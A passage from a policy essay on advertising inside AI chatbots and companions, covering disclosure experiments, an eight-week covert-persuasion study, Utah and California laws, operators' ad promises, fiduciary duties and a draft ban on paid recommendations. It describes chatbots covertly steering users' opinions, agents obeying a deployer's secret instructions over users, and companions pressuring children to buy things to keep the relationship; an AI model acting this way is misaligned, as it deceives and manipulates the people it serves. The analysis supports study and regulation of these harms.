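A disclosure can also fail because people don't see it. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an early version of *Ads that Talk Back*, tested a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers and tailored them to what it inferred about each user. Each of the 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. The labelled version showed the disclosure in the bottom right of the screen, and 49.15% of the participants who used it noticed no ads. With about 60 people in each group, the true figure could be 13 points higher or lower. By contrast, nearly everyone in the political experiment remembered a notice that appeared on a card before the chat and stayed on the screen.

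In Tang and colleagues' experiment, participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies with no ads. When the ads were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Very few clicked on the disclosure, but several asked the chatbot about the ads or asked it to change their privacy settings. A disclosure for an AI companion should therefore also work inside the conversation, so that a user who asks "are you paid to say this?" gets a true answer. The experiment measured trust after at most half an hour of use, which is quite different from relational trust.

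Labels also change where people want ads to appear. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same ad at four points in a chatbot's answer to each of 258 conversations. Human reviewers compared the versions in pairs, with the ad labelled in half the comparisons, and answered six questions about each pair, producing 18,576 judgments. When the ad was labelled, reviewers' preferences shifted towards placing it at the end of the answer.

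The reviewers also tended to dislike the positions where ads were easiest to notice, so an operator that followed its users' preferences could end up with labelled ads that few people read. Because the reviewers judged answers to other people's questions and bought nothing, the study doesn't measure persuasion or relational trust. It also shows that AI models can't yet replace people in this kind of research. Even the most consistent of the eight models tested reversed about a quarter of its judgments when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

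### Learning that the AI has a profit motive

Disclosure can damage trust in the assistant as well as in the product. *Monetizing Intelligence* reports a March 2026 preprint by Haofei Qin, Mingfeng Lin and Han Zhang, *When AI Advertises*, which studied ads for products that users had explicitly asked for. Disclosing the advertising made the AI seem less neutral, which reduced trust in it. This is encouraging for disclosure because it suggests that people connect an ad with the system that shows it. But people don't usually expect a friend to be neutral in the way they want a reference book to be, so a user might forgive a companion for being less than neutral.

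According to Tannenbaum, Matthew Farmer and Dustin Harding found in *Artificial persuasion* (2026) that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce willingness to pay for products an AI recommends, compared with products a human recommends. This fits the idea that people excuse a human salesperson for earning a living but do not excuse software. It also supports stating the commission outright. Tannenbaum's company sells AI sales agents, but a finding that buyers resist them hardly serves its interests. Willingness to pay is closer to a real purchase than an opinion is, but neither measures relational trust.

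The table below compares the experiments that tested whether a notice reduced a chatbot's influence.

| What the notice told people | Experiment | Effect on the chatbot's influence | Contact with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an AI system | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, on policy | None detected | One chat of two to six turns |
| It is an AI system | Ibrahim and colleagues, on personal conflicts | None detected | One chat of eight turns |
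| It may agree with you when you are wrong | Ibrahim and colleagues | No reliable reduction | One chat of eight turns |
| Some products are sponsored | Salvi and colleagues, on books | Down by about 15%, not significant | One session of about 11 minutes |
| It is biased against your party | DiGiuseppe and Robison, on economic policy | Down by 28% | One chat of three rounds |
| What it will argue, how, and that it will hide its goal | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Down by about half | One chat of two to six turns |

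The percentages measure different outcomes, so they don't rank the notices precisely. The notices that worked gave people new information about whose interests the chatbot served. A notice that the chatbot is an AI doesn't give that information, and the word "Sponsored" gives it only to readers who work out what it implies.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

One long experiment suggests that gradual, hidden persuasion may be much weaker than people fear. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

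Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question), compared with 0.36 (about 21 points) for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments which assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation.

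Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepting that AI systems beat expert humans at persuasion in studies but finding no sign of comparable influence outside them. Simon (2026) likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that it may be hard to turn this ability into real influence.

This is good evidence against one worry about companions, that months of small nudges could change what a user believes. It also fits the book experiment, where the chatbot sold less when it had to be subtle. Hints dropped by a companion might not change someone's general attitude to sleep products, even if the operator wanted them to.

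It is weaker evidence about a direct recommendation. Someone who asks which mattress to buy has started the conversation and wants an answer, so the operator doesn't have to force anything on them. The mattress buyer also talks about sleep every night, while a policy opinion may come up only now and then in ordinary use. The companion's suggestion has to work only once, at the moment of purchase, so it is more like the open conversation than the eight weeks of hints.

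Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. They attribute AI's general advantage to its ability to produce a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human length and speed. If AI persuades buyers in the same way, a disclosure label leaves the main source of its influence in place, because the label doesn't limit how much the chatbot can say.

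The eight-week study lasted far longer than the others, but many people use a chatbot daily for spreadsheets and emails without becoming attached to it. The group that had the open conversation had first spent weeks with an ordinary chatbot, and the study had no group of complete newcomers to show whether that familiarity made the final conversation more persuasive. The study didn't test a disclosure in any of its three groups, so it can't show whether one would work on a long-standing user.

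### Testing disclosure on a long relationship

Comparing users' own AI companions with unfamiliar chatbots would test how disclosure works where bonds are deepest, but people who already have companions may differ from everyone else. To create the relationship from scratch, researchers could instead randomly assign people new to AI companions to either a warm companion that remembers them or a plain assistant that forgets each conversation, and have them use it several times a week for at least three months.

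The researchers would measure closeness before any product came up by asking people whether they felt the chatbot understood them, cared about them and would put their interests first. They would also ask how accurate people thought it was, to separate relational trust from ordinary confidence in a useful tool.

Each participant would then receive $100, and the chatbot would recommend a sponsored product related to something they had discussed. They would see either no disclosure, the word "Sponsored", a plain statement of the commission, or the chatbot's actual instructions. They could buy the sponsored product, buy a rival product or keep the money. They must be able to keep the money because the mattress buyer's most important decision is whether to buy a mattress at all. Repeating the offer over several weeks would show whether people stop noticing the disclosure.

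Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 30% of people buy the sponsored product when they see no disclosure, whichever chatbot they use. If a disclosure cut this to 20% with the plain assistant but had no effect with the companion, researchers would need about 620 people in each of the four groups, or 2,500 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the disclosure worked half as well with the companion as with the plain assistant, they would need nearly 10,000 in total. Testing all three kinds of disclosure would require even more participants. Velez and colleagues kept 3,160 people in an experiment for eight weeks, so a study of 2,500 is feasible.

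The experiment is ethically difficult because researchers would encourage some people to grow attached to a chatbot and then use that attachment to sell them something. They could limit the harm by excluding people in crisis, choosing harmless products, refunding every purchase and helping participants end the relationship gradually if they wanted to. An operator could run the version with existing users far more cheaply by showing different notices to different customers, but it would have little reason to publish a finding that its disclosures didn't work.

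## Bans and limits on advertising inside AI conversations

A law can ban ads from a conversation or restrict what information they may use, so that less depends on users noticing a label. These structural limits restrict the conflict of interest itself rather than just disclosing it. For chatbot advertising, they are narrow so far. Utah regulates ads in mental health chatbots, California will soon regulate the ads that companion chatbots show to children, and operators write most of the other rules themselves.

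### A line between commerce and companionship

Figueroa argues that the law should draw a firm line between commercial and relational conversation. He relies on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. For example, a patient tells a doctor about symptoms to get treatment. If the doctor passes them on to the patient's employer, the doctor breaks the norms of that setting, even if the information is accurate and the employer keeps it secret.

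On this view, someone who tells an AI companion about months of bad sleep wants comfort or understanding, and an operator that uses what they said to sell them a mattress breaks the norms under which they shared it. Figueroa applies the idea to the conversation as well as the data. Once a companion might be selling something, the user can no longer take its concern at face value. His examples are a chatbot that suggests a mindfulness app when a user mentions stress, and a "ghostbot" (a chatbot that imitates a dead relative) that nudges the mourner to buy things that remind them of that relative. Each purchase may be small, but he expects the losses to add up.

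Figueroa finds the same concern with settings in existing US law. A 2010 statute restricts outside sellers who appear just after an online purchase, when customers believe they have finished buying. In 1997 the FTC objected to the cartoon character Joe Camel, which he describes as cigarette advertising disguised as children's entertainment. Neither closely matches the mattress case, because the statute covers sellers who get a customer's payment details from another shop, and Joe Camel promoted a product that children couldn't legally buy.

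Figueroa proposes amending companion chatbot laws to keep conversations free of advertising "embedded within dialogue or attributed to the chatbot's persona", with no exception for labelled ads. He also quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove's point that AI can manipulate people who know it is a simulation. The article isn't entirely consistent, since its abstract calls for a ban on undisclosed promotion, which suggests that a label would be enough, and the sentence before the proposal describes the target as advertising "cloaked as non-commercial".

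As written, the amendment would prohibit the companion from pitching the mattress even if a clear notice disclosed the 8% commission. It probably wouldn't prohibit a labelled ad in a box under the reply, because that ad is neither part of the dialogue nor attributed to the companion.

### Objections to the line

Users may want product advice. Someone who sleeps badly might be glad to hear about a good mattress, and a companion with details of their sore back and budget could advise them better than most shops. The amendment restricts only advertising, so a companion could still recommend a mattress if its operator earned nothing from the sale. The case is harder when a user asks for a recommendation and gets a paid one. Lawmakers could make an exception for requests, but operators could easily exploit it by having the companion ask, "Would you like me to find something for your back?" and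 treating a yes as a request.

Intimate conversations are also hard to separate from ordinary ones. A conversation can move from a father's death to flowers for the funeral within a few messages. Lawmakers could regulate apps that operators sell as companions, which is fairly easy to enforce but doesn't protect people who confide in ChatGPT. Or they could regulate intimate conversations on any app. That would cover ChatGPT, but the operator's software would have to classify which conversations are intimate, and an operator that sells ads has a reason to classify few of them that way.

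Finally, advertising helps pay for free access. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's free tier as supported by advertising. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), internal documents projected that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. The need for revenue is a serious objection to banning all ads, but a much weaker one to Figueroa's amendment, which would leave ad boxes alone. The amendment would also cost companion apps little at present, since he finds that they have not yet fully built conversational advertising into their businesses. He wants lawmakers to act before they do, because a business is hard to change once it depends on the revenue.

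Figueroa's argument seems weakest on what users expect. He assumes they regard companion conversations as non-commercial, but many already pay for subscriptions and see sales prompts. If ads become common, people may come to expect them, and a theory based only on expectations would then provide no grounds for objecting. Nissenbaum also judges a new practice by whether it serves the purpose of the setting. That is a better basis for the ban, because a commission on a mattress sale doesn't serve companionship, even if people get used to it.

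### Utah's rules for mental health chatbots

Utah's HB 452, which took effect on 7 May 2025, covers generative AI systems that hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist (Utah Code, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health*, 2025). The law applies only if the supplier claims that the system can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. It protects adults and children equally.

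The law allows a mental health chatbot to advertise a specific product during a conversation, but only if the chatbot clearly identifies the ad and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote or recommend the product. The chatbot would have to disclose the mattress maker's commission agreement, but not the amount of the commission.

Its limits on data are stricter. A supplier may not use what a Utah user tells the chatbot to do any of the following:

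- decide whether to show the user an ad, "unless the advertisement is for the mental health chatbot itself"
- decide which product or type of product to advertise
- "customize how an advertisement is presented to the Utah user"

These limits apply no matter how clearly the supplier labels the ad. They may come close to banning ads in the chatbot's own voice, because a language model that writes a pitch into its reply normally tailors the wording to what the user has just said. Showing every user the same prewritten ad would be safer for the supplier.

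The exception for the chatbot's own ads is awkward because it apparently lets a supplier treat a user's account of a bad night as a reason to show an ad for its premium plan. But the exception appears only in the rule on whether to show an ad, so the supplier still couldn't tailor the ad's content to what the user had said.

Utah also prohibits the supplier from selling or sharing what users say, with some exceptions for identifiable health information, such as sharing it with a contractor that helps run the chatbot. The chatbot may still recommend seeing a licensed professional, including a specific one. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order the supplier to give up money it made by breaking the law.

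These limits may not protect the mattress buyer, because an operator that sells friendship isn't obviously offering therapy. The case for coverage would be stronger if the operator advertised the companion as a way to manage insomnia, which psychiatrists can diagnose as a disorder.

### California's SB 1119

California's governor signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Its advertising rules start on 1 July 2027 and protect users under 18. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the chaptered version, the text that became law.

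An operator may not aim ads at a child "using personal information about the child in a conversational chat with the child" or show ads based on the child's activity across other companies' sites and apps. It may show "age-appropriate contextual advertising during a usage session" based on the child's age, approximate location, device and any "expressed interest in goods or services" during that session, but it may not use this information to build a profile of the child. It must "clearly and conspicuously label as an advertisement any advertising displayed to a child user."

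Suppose the mattress buyer were 16. If they told the companion that they lay awake because their parents were fighting, the operator couldn't use that to target an ad, but if they said they wanted a new mattress, the operator could show a labelled mattress ad in the same session. "My bed is killing my back" falls between the two, and the law doesn't define an "expressed interest".

A separate section requires reasonable measures to stop the companion from "facilitating advertising during chat conversation" that breaks these rules. It exempts "product or service recommendations that a user explicitly requests in conversation" but does not specify whether the exemption still applies if the operator earns a commission. The exemption covers only that clause, not the labelling and targeting rules in another section, so a paid answer to "which mattress should I buy?" would probably still need a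 label if it counts as advertising.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from asking a child for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship with the companion chatbot". For example, a companion could tell a 16-year-old what the premium plan costs, but not that it will forget them unless they upgrade.

Other parts of the law are meant to limit the attachment that makes a recommendation persuasive. By default, the companion can't keep memories between conversations, and a child can use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. An operator that followed all these rules would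 have trouble creating a companion that a child confides in for eight months.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can also sue over in-chat advertising, but a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000. A teenager who paid $1,500 for a mattress worth $900 would have lost $600, which is too little for such a claim.

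An operator that doesn't check ages must give all its users the children's protections, including the advertising rules, so some adults could benefit by accident. An operator that earns a lot from personalised ads will presumably check ages instead, and one that does can still use what adults confide in the AI to sell to them.

### Laws in other states

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November. The group's March overview, *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), described proposals that went as far as banning the sale of chat logs or the use of users' messages for advertising.

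Few of these advertising proposals seem to have become law. Of the 16 enacted measures listed in an August edition of the tracker, by Gluck and Fryc (2026), only Utah's HB 452 has the codes for advertising within chats and for sharing chat logs with advertisers. Utah's HB 438, which also has the code for advertising within chats, failed. California's SB 1119 was still in the legislature at the time.

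Most of the new laws address dangers other than advertising. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, twelve states enacted companion chatbot laws in 2026, and all the laws require reminders that the user is talking to an AI. In experiments, such reminders had no detectable effect on a chatbot's persuasiveness. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Washington's law, much like California's, restricts asking minors for gifts or purchases that a companion presents as necessary to keep the relationship going. Washington's restriction wouldn't cover an ordinary product recommendation, such as a friendly suggestion to buy a mattress.

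These advertising limits leave out most adults. Utah protects adults only when they use a mental health chatbot, and the advertising rules in California and Washington protect minors. It is less clear whether these laws cover general assistants. California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so ChatGPT might qualify even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion. In Utah, the answer depends largely on whether a reasonable person would believe that the assistant can help with a mental health condition. Many people use general assistants for this, but a court might decide that a general-purpose product isn't a mental health chatbot.

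Any state that extends these limits to adults can expect a constitutional challenge, because advertising is a form of protected speech.

### What operators promise

OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers depends on keeping the two apart. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run on separate systems, and the model can't see an ad unless the user chooses to share it and ask about it. This safeguard is useful because drug ads in the text that models read have changed which treatments the models chose.

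OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's ad system separate from the system that generates answers, but the ad system still uses the conversation to propose ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Users can stop it from also using past chats and memories, and OpenAI didn't initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

Advertisers don't see the conversations, but they can send some information to OpenAI. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* quotes a provision under which OpenAI could learn what users bought from an advertiser and use this to improve its ads.

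OpenAI changed its rules on sensitive subjects several times during 2026, as Southern and OpenAI's own pages record:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| February | No ads near sensitive or regulated topics |
| April | Medical, legal and financial advice no longer blocked by default, but sensitive conversations still off limits |
| July | Detailed lists of which health and finance advertisers qualify, and where |
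| August | New rules on housing and job listings; ads for legal services still barred |
| November | Licensed US professionals may advertise legal services |

OpenAI described the April change as a "more precise approach", which is fair in one sense, because somebody comparing dental plans isn't necessarily vulnerable. But in August the launch announcement still contained the original promise, even though OpenAI had updated the post three times for other reasons. A user who relied on that promise would have expected more protection than the current rules gave.

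The November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) keeps ads out of conversations that involve sensitive health conditions, grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. It also keeps them out of conversations that involve "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including exclusive attachment or displacement of human support." This is close to Figueroa's line, and for adults it goes further than the state laws described here. However, a passing reference to one of these subjects doesn't necessarily keep ads out.

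OpenAI prohibits ads for gambling, alcohol and dating apps. It allows approved US advertisers to promote dietary supplements, personal loans and minimally invasive cosmetic procedures. France bans influencers from promoting such procedures.

Anthropic took a simpler position in February 2026, when it announced that its assistant, Claude, would remain free of ads. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers and product placements that users hadn't asked for. It argued, for example, that when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads could explore the possible causes, while one that depends on ads has a reason to look for a chance to sell something. Anthropic did not rule out changing the policy but promised to explain any change. Its promise is easier to check than OpenAI's because any ad would break it, though hidden influence on answers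 would be as hard to detect in Claude as in any other assistant.

Google's January statement on the Gemini app covered only its current plans, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026), so it is weaker than a promise never to have ads there. Qiu and Mei found that Google uses advertisers' existing campaigns and its usual auctions for ads in AI Overviews. Microsoft introduces the ads below Copilot's answers with an "ad voice", which makes the line Figueroa wants to draw less clear than a plain box does.

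### What an outsider can check

Anyone can see whether an ad is labeled and separate from the answer. Researchers can also count ads by subject, but the counts are easy to misread. Southern describes a July study by SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, which found ads on 28.69% of its commercial healthcare prompts in ChatGPT. The company chose commercial questions and didn't publish them, so the figure doesn't show whether any ads appeared in personal conversations about illness. It therefore doesn't establish a breach of OpenAI's rules on health.

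A better test would use conversations that clearly fall under the policy. Testers could write hundreds of chats about grief, insomnia or loneliness, run them through ad-supported accounts and publish the chats and the ads. Friedler and colleagues have shown that simulated accounts can collect ads on this scale. Emotional dependence would be harder to simulate because it may take months to become apparent.

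Testers could check whether an AI uses past conversations to target ads by creating two groups of accounts, one with a history of conversations about sleepless nights and the other with a history of conversations about recipes. They would then ask the same question about decorating a bedroom from every account. If the first group received many more mattress ads, the past conversations would be the likely reason.

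The promise that ads don't affect answers is the hardest to verify. OpenAI lets users on the Free plan turn off ads in return for lower limits and fewer features, which allows a partial test. Testers could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from free accounts with and without ads, and count how often it recommends a current advertiser to each group. A large difference would be strong evidence against the promise. Finding no difference wouldn't prove the promise true, because a payment could have changed the model's answers to both groups equally, which only an auditor with inside access could rule out.

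In March, OpenAI reported that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but outsiders can't check its metrics. Steady trust also isn't evidence that users are safe, since people who don't notice they're being influenced have no reason to trust the assistant less.

### Four limits in the mattress case

Each limit would stop a different part of the sale:

| Limit | What it would stop | What it would still allow |
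|---|---|---|
| Separating ads from answers | An answer that favours the mattress because of the commission | A labelled mattress ad just below a sympathetic reply |
| Banning promotion in the companion's own voice | The companion's paid pitch, even with a label | The same ad in a box |
| Barring the use of confided information for targeting | Choosing this user, or this product, because of what they said about their sleep | A mattress ad that every user sees |
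| Excluding sensitive moments or products | Any ad during the conversation about insomnia, if the operator counts it as sensitive | The same ad the next morning, when the user asks about curtains |

Banning promotion in the companion's own voice would probably help the mattress buyer most. It removes the pitch that draws on the buyer's trust in their relationship with the companion, and experiments suggest that persuasion by a chatbot matters far more than the position of a sponsored product. The ban is also fairly easy to enforce against an operator that tells its model to promote a brand, provided an inspector can read the instructions. It does little about subtler influence, such as a companion that keeps blaming the old bed but never names a product.

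A rule that keeps ads separate from a chatbot's answers depends more on what the operator counts as an ad than a rule about what a companion chatbot says. OpenAI's promise is about advertisers, so it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that recommends its own operator's premium plan. A rule about what the companion says could cover both outside products and the operator's own.

Limits on targeting protect what people confide to an AI, even when the ad is only a box on the screen. If the ad is ready-made and generic, the user at least knows that the operator didn't choose it because of something they admitted. These limits also make ads less relevant, so they probably earn less. California's compromise preserves some of that relevance and revenue by allowing ads based on an interest a child has just expressed in a product. Applied to adults, it would block ads targeted at someone who mentions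 only a bad night, but allow them for someone who says they are thinking of replacing their bed.

Banning ads for sensitive products would not help here, because the product is a mattress. Banning ads at sensitive moments could help a great deal, but that rule suits a general assistant better than a companion app. Most ChatGPT conversations are not intimate, so OpenAI can give up ads in the ones that are and still run a large advertising business. A companion app that applied the same rule honestly would have to keep ads out of many of its conversations. Its operator would be under pressure to define loneliness or dependence so narrowly that hardly anyone qualified.

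The limits work better together. A ban on promotion in the companion's voice, combined with Utah's limits on data, would leave the mattress maker with only a labelled, untargeted ad under the reply. The operator would also have to keep advertising income out of the companion's training. Otherwise the companion could learn to steer conversations towards subjects that attract expensive ads, even if no advertiser changed an answer.

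## Duties of loyalty and bans on payment for recommendations

A duty of loyalty legally requires an adviser to put the interests of the person advised ahead of their own. If a companion chatbot's operator owed its users this duty, it would have to put them first in everything from the companion's tone to the products it recommends. A ban on payment is narrower, since it would stop the mattress maker from paying for recommendations but let the operator otherwise run its business as before. Financial regulators have tried both approaches, and the results give some idea of how each might work for AI.

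### What loyalty requires

Lawyers, trustees and many investment advisers are fiduciaries, which means they must act for someone else's benefit. A lawyer can't secretly take money from the other side, and a trustee can't sell the trust's house to herself at a bargain price. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that the common law places a similar duty on anyone who acts as another person's agent.

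The duty of loyalty exists mainly because clients have to rely on people they can't check. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), the legal scholar Jack Balkin points out that clients lack the skill to monitor a doctor or lawyer, and that these professionals encourage clients to trust them.

A fiduciary can breach the duty of loyalty without harming anyone. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from. She breaches the duty even if the venture succeeds, because her own interest influenced the decision. An operator that owed this duty therefore couldn't defend the mattress commission by showing that the user now sleeps well. The FTC's unfairness test, by contrast, requires substantial injury.

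What loyalty requires is less clear when the user's wishes and interests differ. In *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, Greenwood imagines a man who asks his AI agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent would compare machines by his criteria, which is fairly simple because he has already decided to buy one. It is harder to know what a loyal agent should do when someone complains of poor sleep and hasn't decided to buy anything.

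In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Richards and Hartzog distinguish two kinds of loyalty. Lawyers, doctors and financial managers generally advise their clients and then follow their instructions, even unwise ones. The trustee of a teenage orphan must instead serve the teenager's best interests, and so can refuse to pay for a sports car and spend the money on education. Richards and Hartzog prefer the second kind for technology companies because few users understand the companies' systems well enough to give informed instructions.

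They admit that this is somewhat paternalistic, and they limit the duty to what the user has entrusted to the company. A dating app would have to look after its users' interests in dating, but not remind them to brush their teeth. This limit hardly narrows the duty for an AI companion, because people may talk to it about almost anything.

### From data companies to AI systems

Balkin proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries". Like doctors, these companies encourage trust and do work that their customers can't monitor. He accepted that their duties might be narrower than a doctor's and would depend on the kind of trust each business invited.

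Richards and Hartzog would impose a duty of loyalty on companies that invite users' trust, control what they see and do through the service, and leave them vulnerable if that trust is abused. The duty would prohibit these companies from designing products or using data against users' best interests. For example, a map app couldn't send a driver on a longer route to please an advertiser. An AI companion does something similar if it recommends a mattress to someone who needs a doctor.

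The best-known objection comes from Khan and Pozen (2019). In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they point out that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. *Symposium*, their summary of the argument, uses Facebook as the example. What is good for Facebook's users is often bad for its shareholders, and its paying customers are advertisers. A duty to users would therefore either divide the directors' loyalties or require a different business model.

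Richards and Hartzog reply that the law can rank these duties and should put vulnerable users first. Partners in a law firm owe duties to one another that sometimes give way to their duties to clients. Companies also pursue profit while obeying negligence and minimum wage laws. This reply works best for specific rules. Directors who turn down an illegal commission aren't betraying their shareholders. But if they must decide every day what "best interests" means, they have many chances to favour profit without anyone noticing.

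Khan and Pozen also argue that Facebook provides access to a network, not individual judgement as a doctor does. That objection is much weaker against an AI companion, which advises one person about their own life. Their worry about complacency is harder to dismiss, because an operator that advertised its duty of loyalty might strengthen users' relational trust while changing very little about how it makes money.

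### Loyalty for assistants and agents

Lange bases the duty on how companies design their AI systems. If an assistant seems attentive and concerned for the user, its developer has in effect undertaken to act in the user's interest, whatever the terms of service say. He thinks this applies most strongly to companion AIs, but also to a general assistant that someone has used for months and given a lot of personal information.

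On Lange's account, a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, for instance by separating the staff who design the assistant's behaviour from those responsible for engagement. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, is more lenient and allows an AI adviser to disclose a conflict, eliminate it or refuse to advise.

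Erickson's version might allow the mattress commission with a notice at the top of the message, while Lange's would require the operator to give up the commission, since nothing prevents it from doing so. Lange sees a company's interest in keeping users engaged as the harder problem, because that interest can be part of the training. A ban on commissions wouldn't solve that problem.

Existing agency law may not help users much. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), an AI agent that follows its deployer's secret instructions over the user's would legally be the deployer's agent. It would then owe loyalty to the deployer, so lawmakers would probably have to pass a statute to create a duty to the user.

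Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose making both developers and deployers of AI agents fiduciaries, especially in fields such as finance and health. They argue that disclosure works poorly for agents because the user may never see the options the agent rejected. Yet they define the duty as freedom from "undisclosed conflicts of interest", which could still allow a commission that the operator discloses.

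Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would require providers to register with the FTC and prohibit agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists a 2025 North Carolina bill, SB 624, under "Duty of Loyalty" but doesn't record it as passed.

### Commissions in financial advice

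The United States and Britain have dealt differently with the same conflict of interest in financial advice. If a fund company pays an adviser 3% of what a client invests, the adviser's reason for recommending its funds is much the same as the operator's reason for recommending the mattress.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019, and brokers have had to comply since June 2020. A broker recommending an investment must act in the customer's best interest and can't put the firm's interests first. The firm must disclose important conflicts of interest and reduce the incentives that could bias its staff. It must also end short-term sales contests and quotas for particular securities. But brokers can still earn commissions on what they recommend.

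Since 31 December 2012, Britain has banned fund companies from paying firms commission for new investment advice they give to ordinary people. The firms must agree a charge with the client instead. Clients can have the charge deducted from the investment, so they don't need cash up front. The ban doesn't cover mortgages or ordinary life insurance.

The consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the British reform for the regulator in 2014 and found that, as expected, advisers sold less of the products that had paid high commissions and more of those that had paid little or none, such as index funds. Index funds' share of the money in British investment funds grew from roughly 9% at the end of 2012 to about 11% two years later. Index funds were also growing in countries without a ban, so the ban can't explain the whole increase.

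The ban made investment products cheaper, but not clearly advice. Europe Economics found that product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commissions, while some clients probably paid more for advice. By 2020, the regulator put average advice charges at 2.4% of the investment at the start and 0.8% a year afterwards. On £100,000 over ten years, ignoring growth, that comes to £10,400. A typical commission of 3% up front and 0.5% a year would have come to £8,000, though clients now often get regular reviews as well.

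Advice also became harder to get for people with small savings. The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, partly because the same reform required better qualifications and partly because banks were leaving the market. The share of advice firms that required clients to have more than £100,000 rose from 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. In 2024, only about 9% of British adults had received full financial advice in the previous year.

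The effect of Regulation Best Interest is harder to isolate, because it took effect nationwide at once during the pandemic. There is better evidence on a stricter rule that the U.S. Department of Labor issued in 2016, which made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. The economists Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang studied its effect on variable annuities, a complicated retirement product. They found that sales had been about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. After the government proposed the rule, sales of high-cost annuities fell by 52%.

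A federal court struck the rule down in 2018. The rule had allowed commissions under certain conditions, so a strict duty of loyalty can apparently change what advisers sell even without a ban on commissions. These results don't directly compare a ban with disclosure, but they suggest that changing advisers' obligations or pay can considerably affect what they recommend.

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a similar requirement for software. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that led their predictive technology to put the firm's interests ahead of an investor's, and disclosing the conflict wouldn't have been enough. Firms objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. A rule about payments would be easier to define, since it wouldn't need to cover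 every interest a company might have or every tool it might use.

### A draft payment ban

The draft below follows the Anti-Kickback Statute, which applies to both the payer and the recipient and doesn't allow disclosure as a defence. The draft would cover any AI system that consumers could reasonably believe was advising them or acting for them.

1. Nobody who profits from the sale of a product may give an AI system's operator anything of value in return for the system recommending, ranking, choosing or buying that product, or steering a user towards it.
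2. The operator may not request or accept such a payment. Nor may its parent company, its staff, the developer of its model or the suppliers of its search and shopping tools.
3. Payment includes money, shares, discounts, free computing and access to data. If the amount depends on recommendations or on the sales that follow them, the law presumes that it pays for recommendations.
4. The payment is unlawful even if the user knows about it or agrees to it.
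5. The operator may not instruct or train the system to promote the operator's own products. The system may answer questions about them.
6. A labelled advertisement outside the system's answers is not a recommendation, as long as it doesn't affect those answers.
7. An operator that breaks these rules must pay the user whatever it received for the recommendation. The regulator may also fine both the operator and the company that paid.

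The reference to data in the third clause comes from *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three US advocacy groups. It defines an advertisement to include promotion in exchange for "access to data". Without those words, a mattress maker could give the operator a list of its customers instead of $120 per sale.

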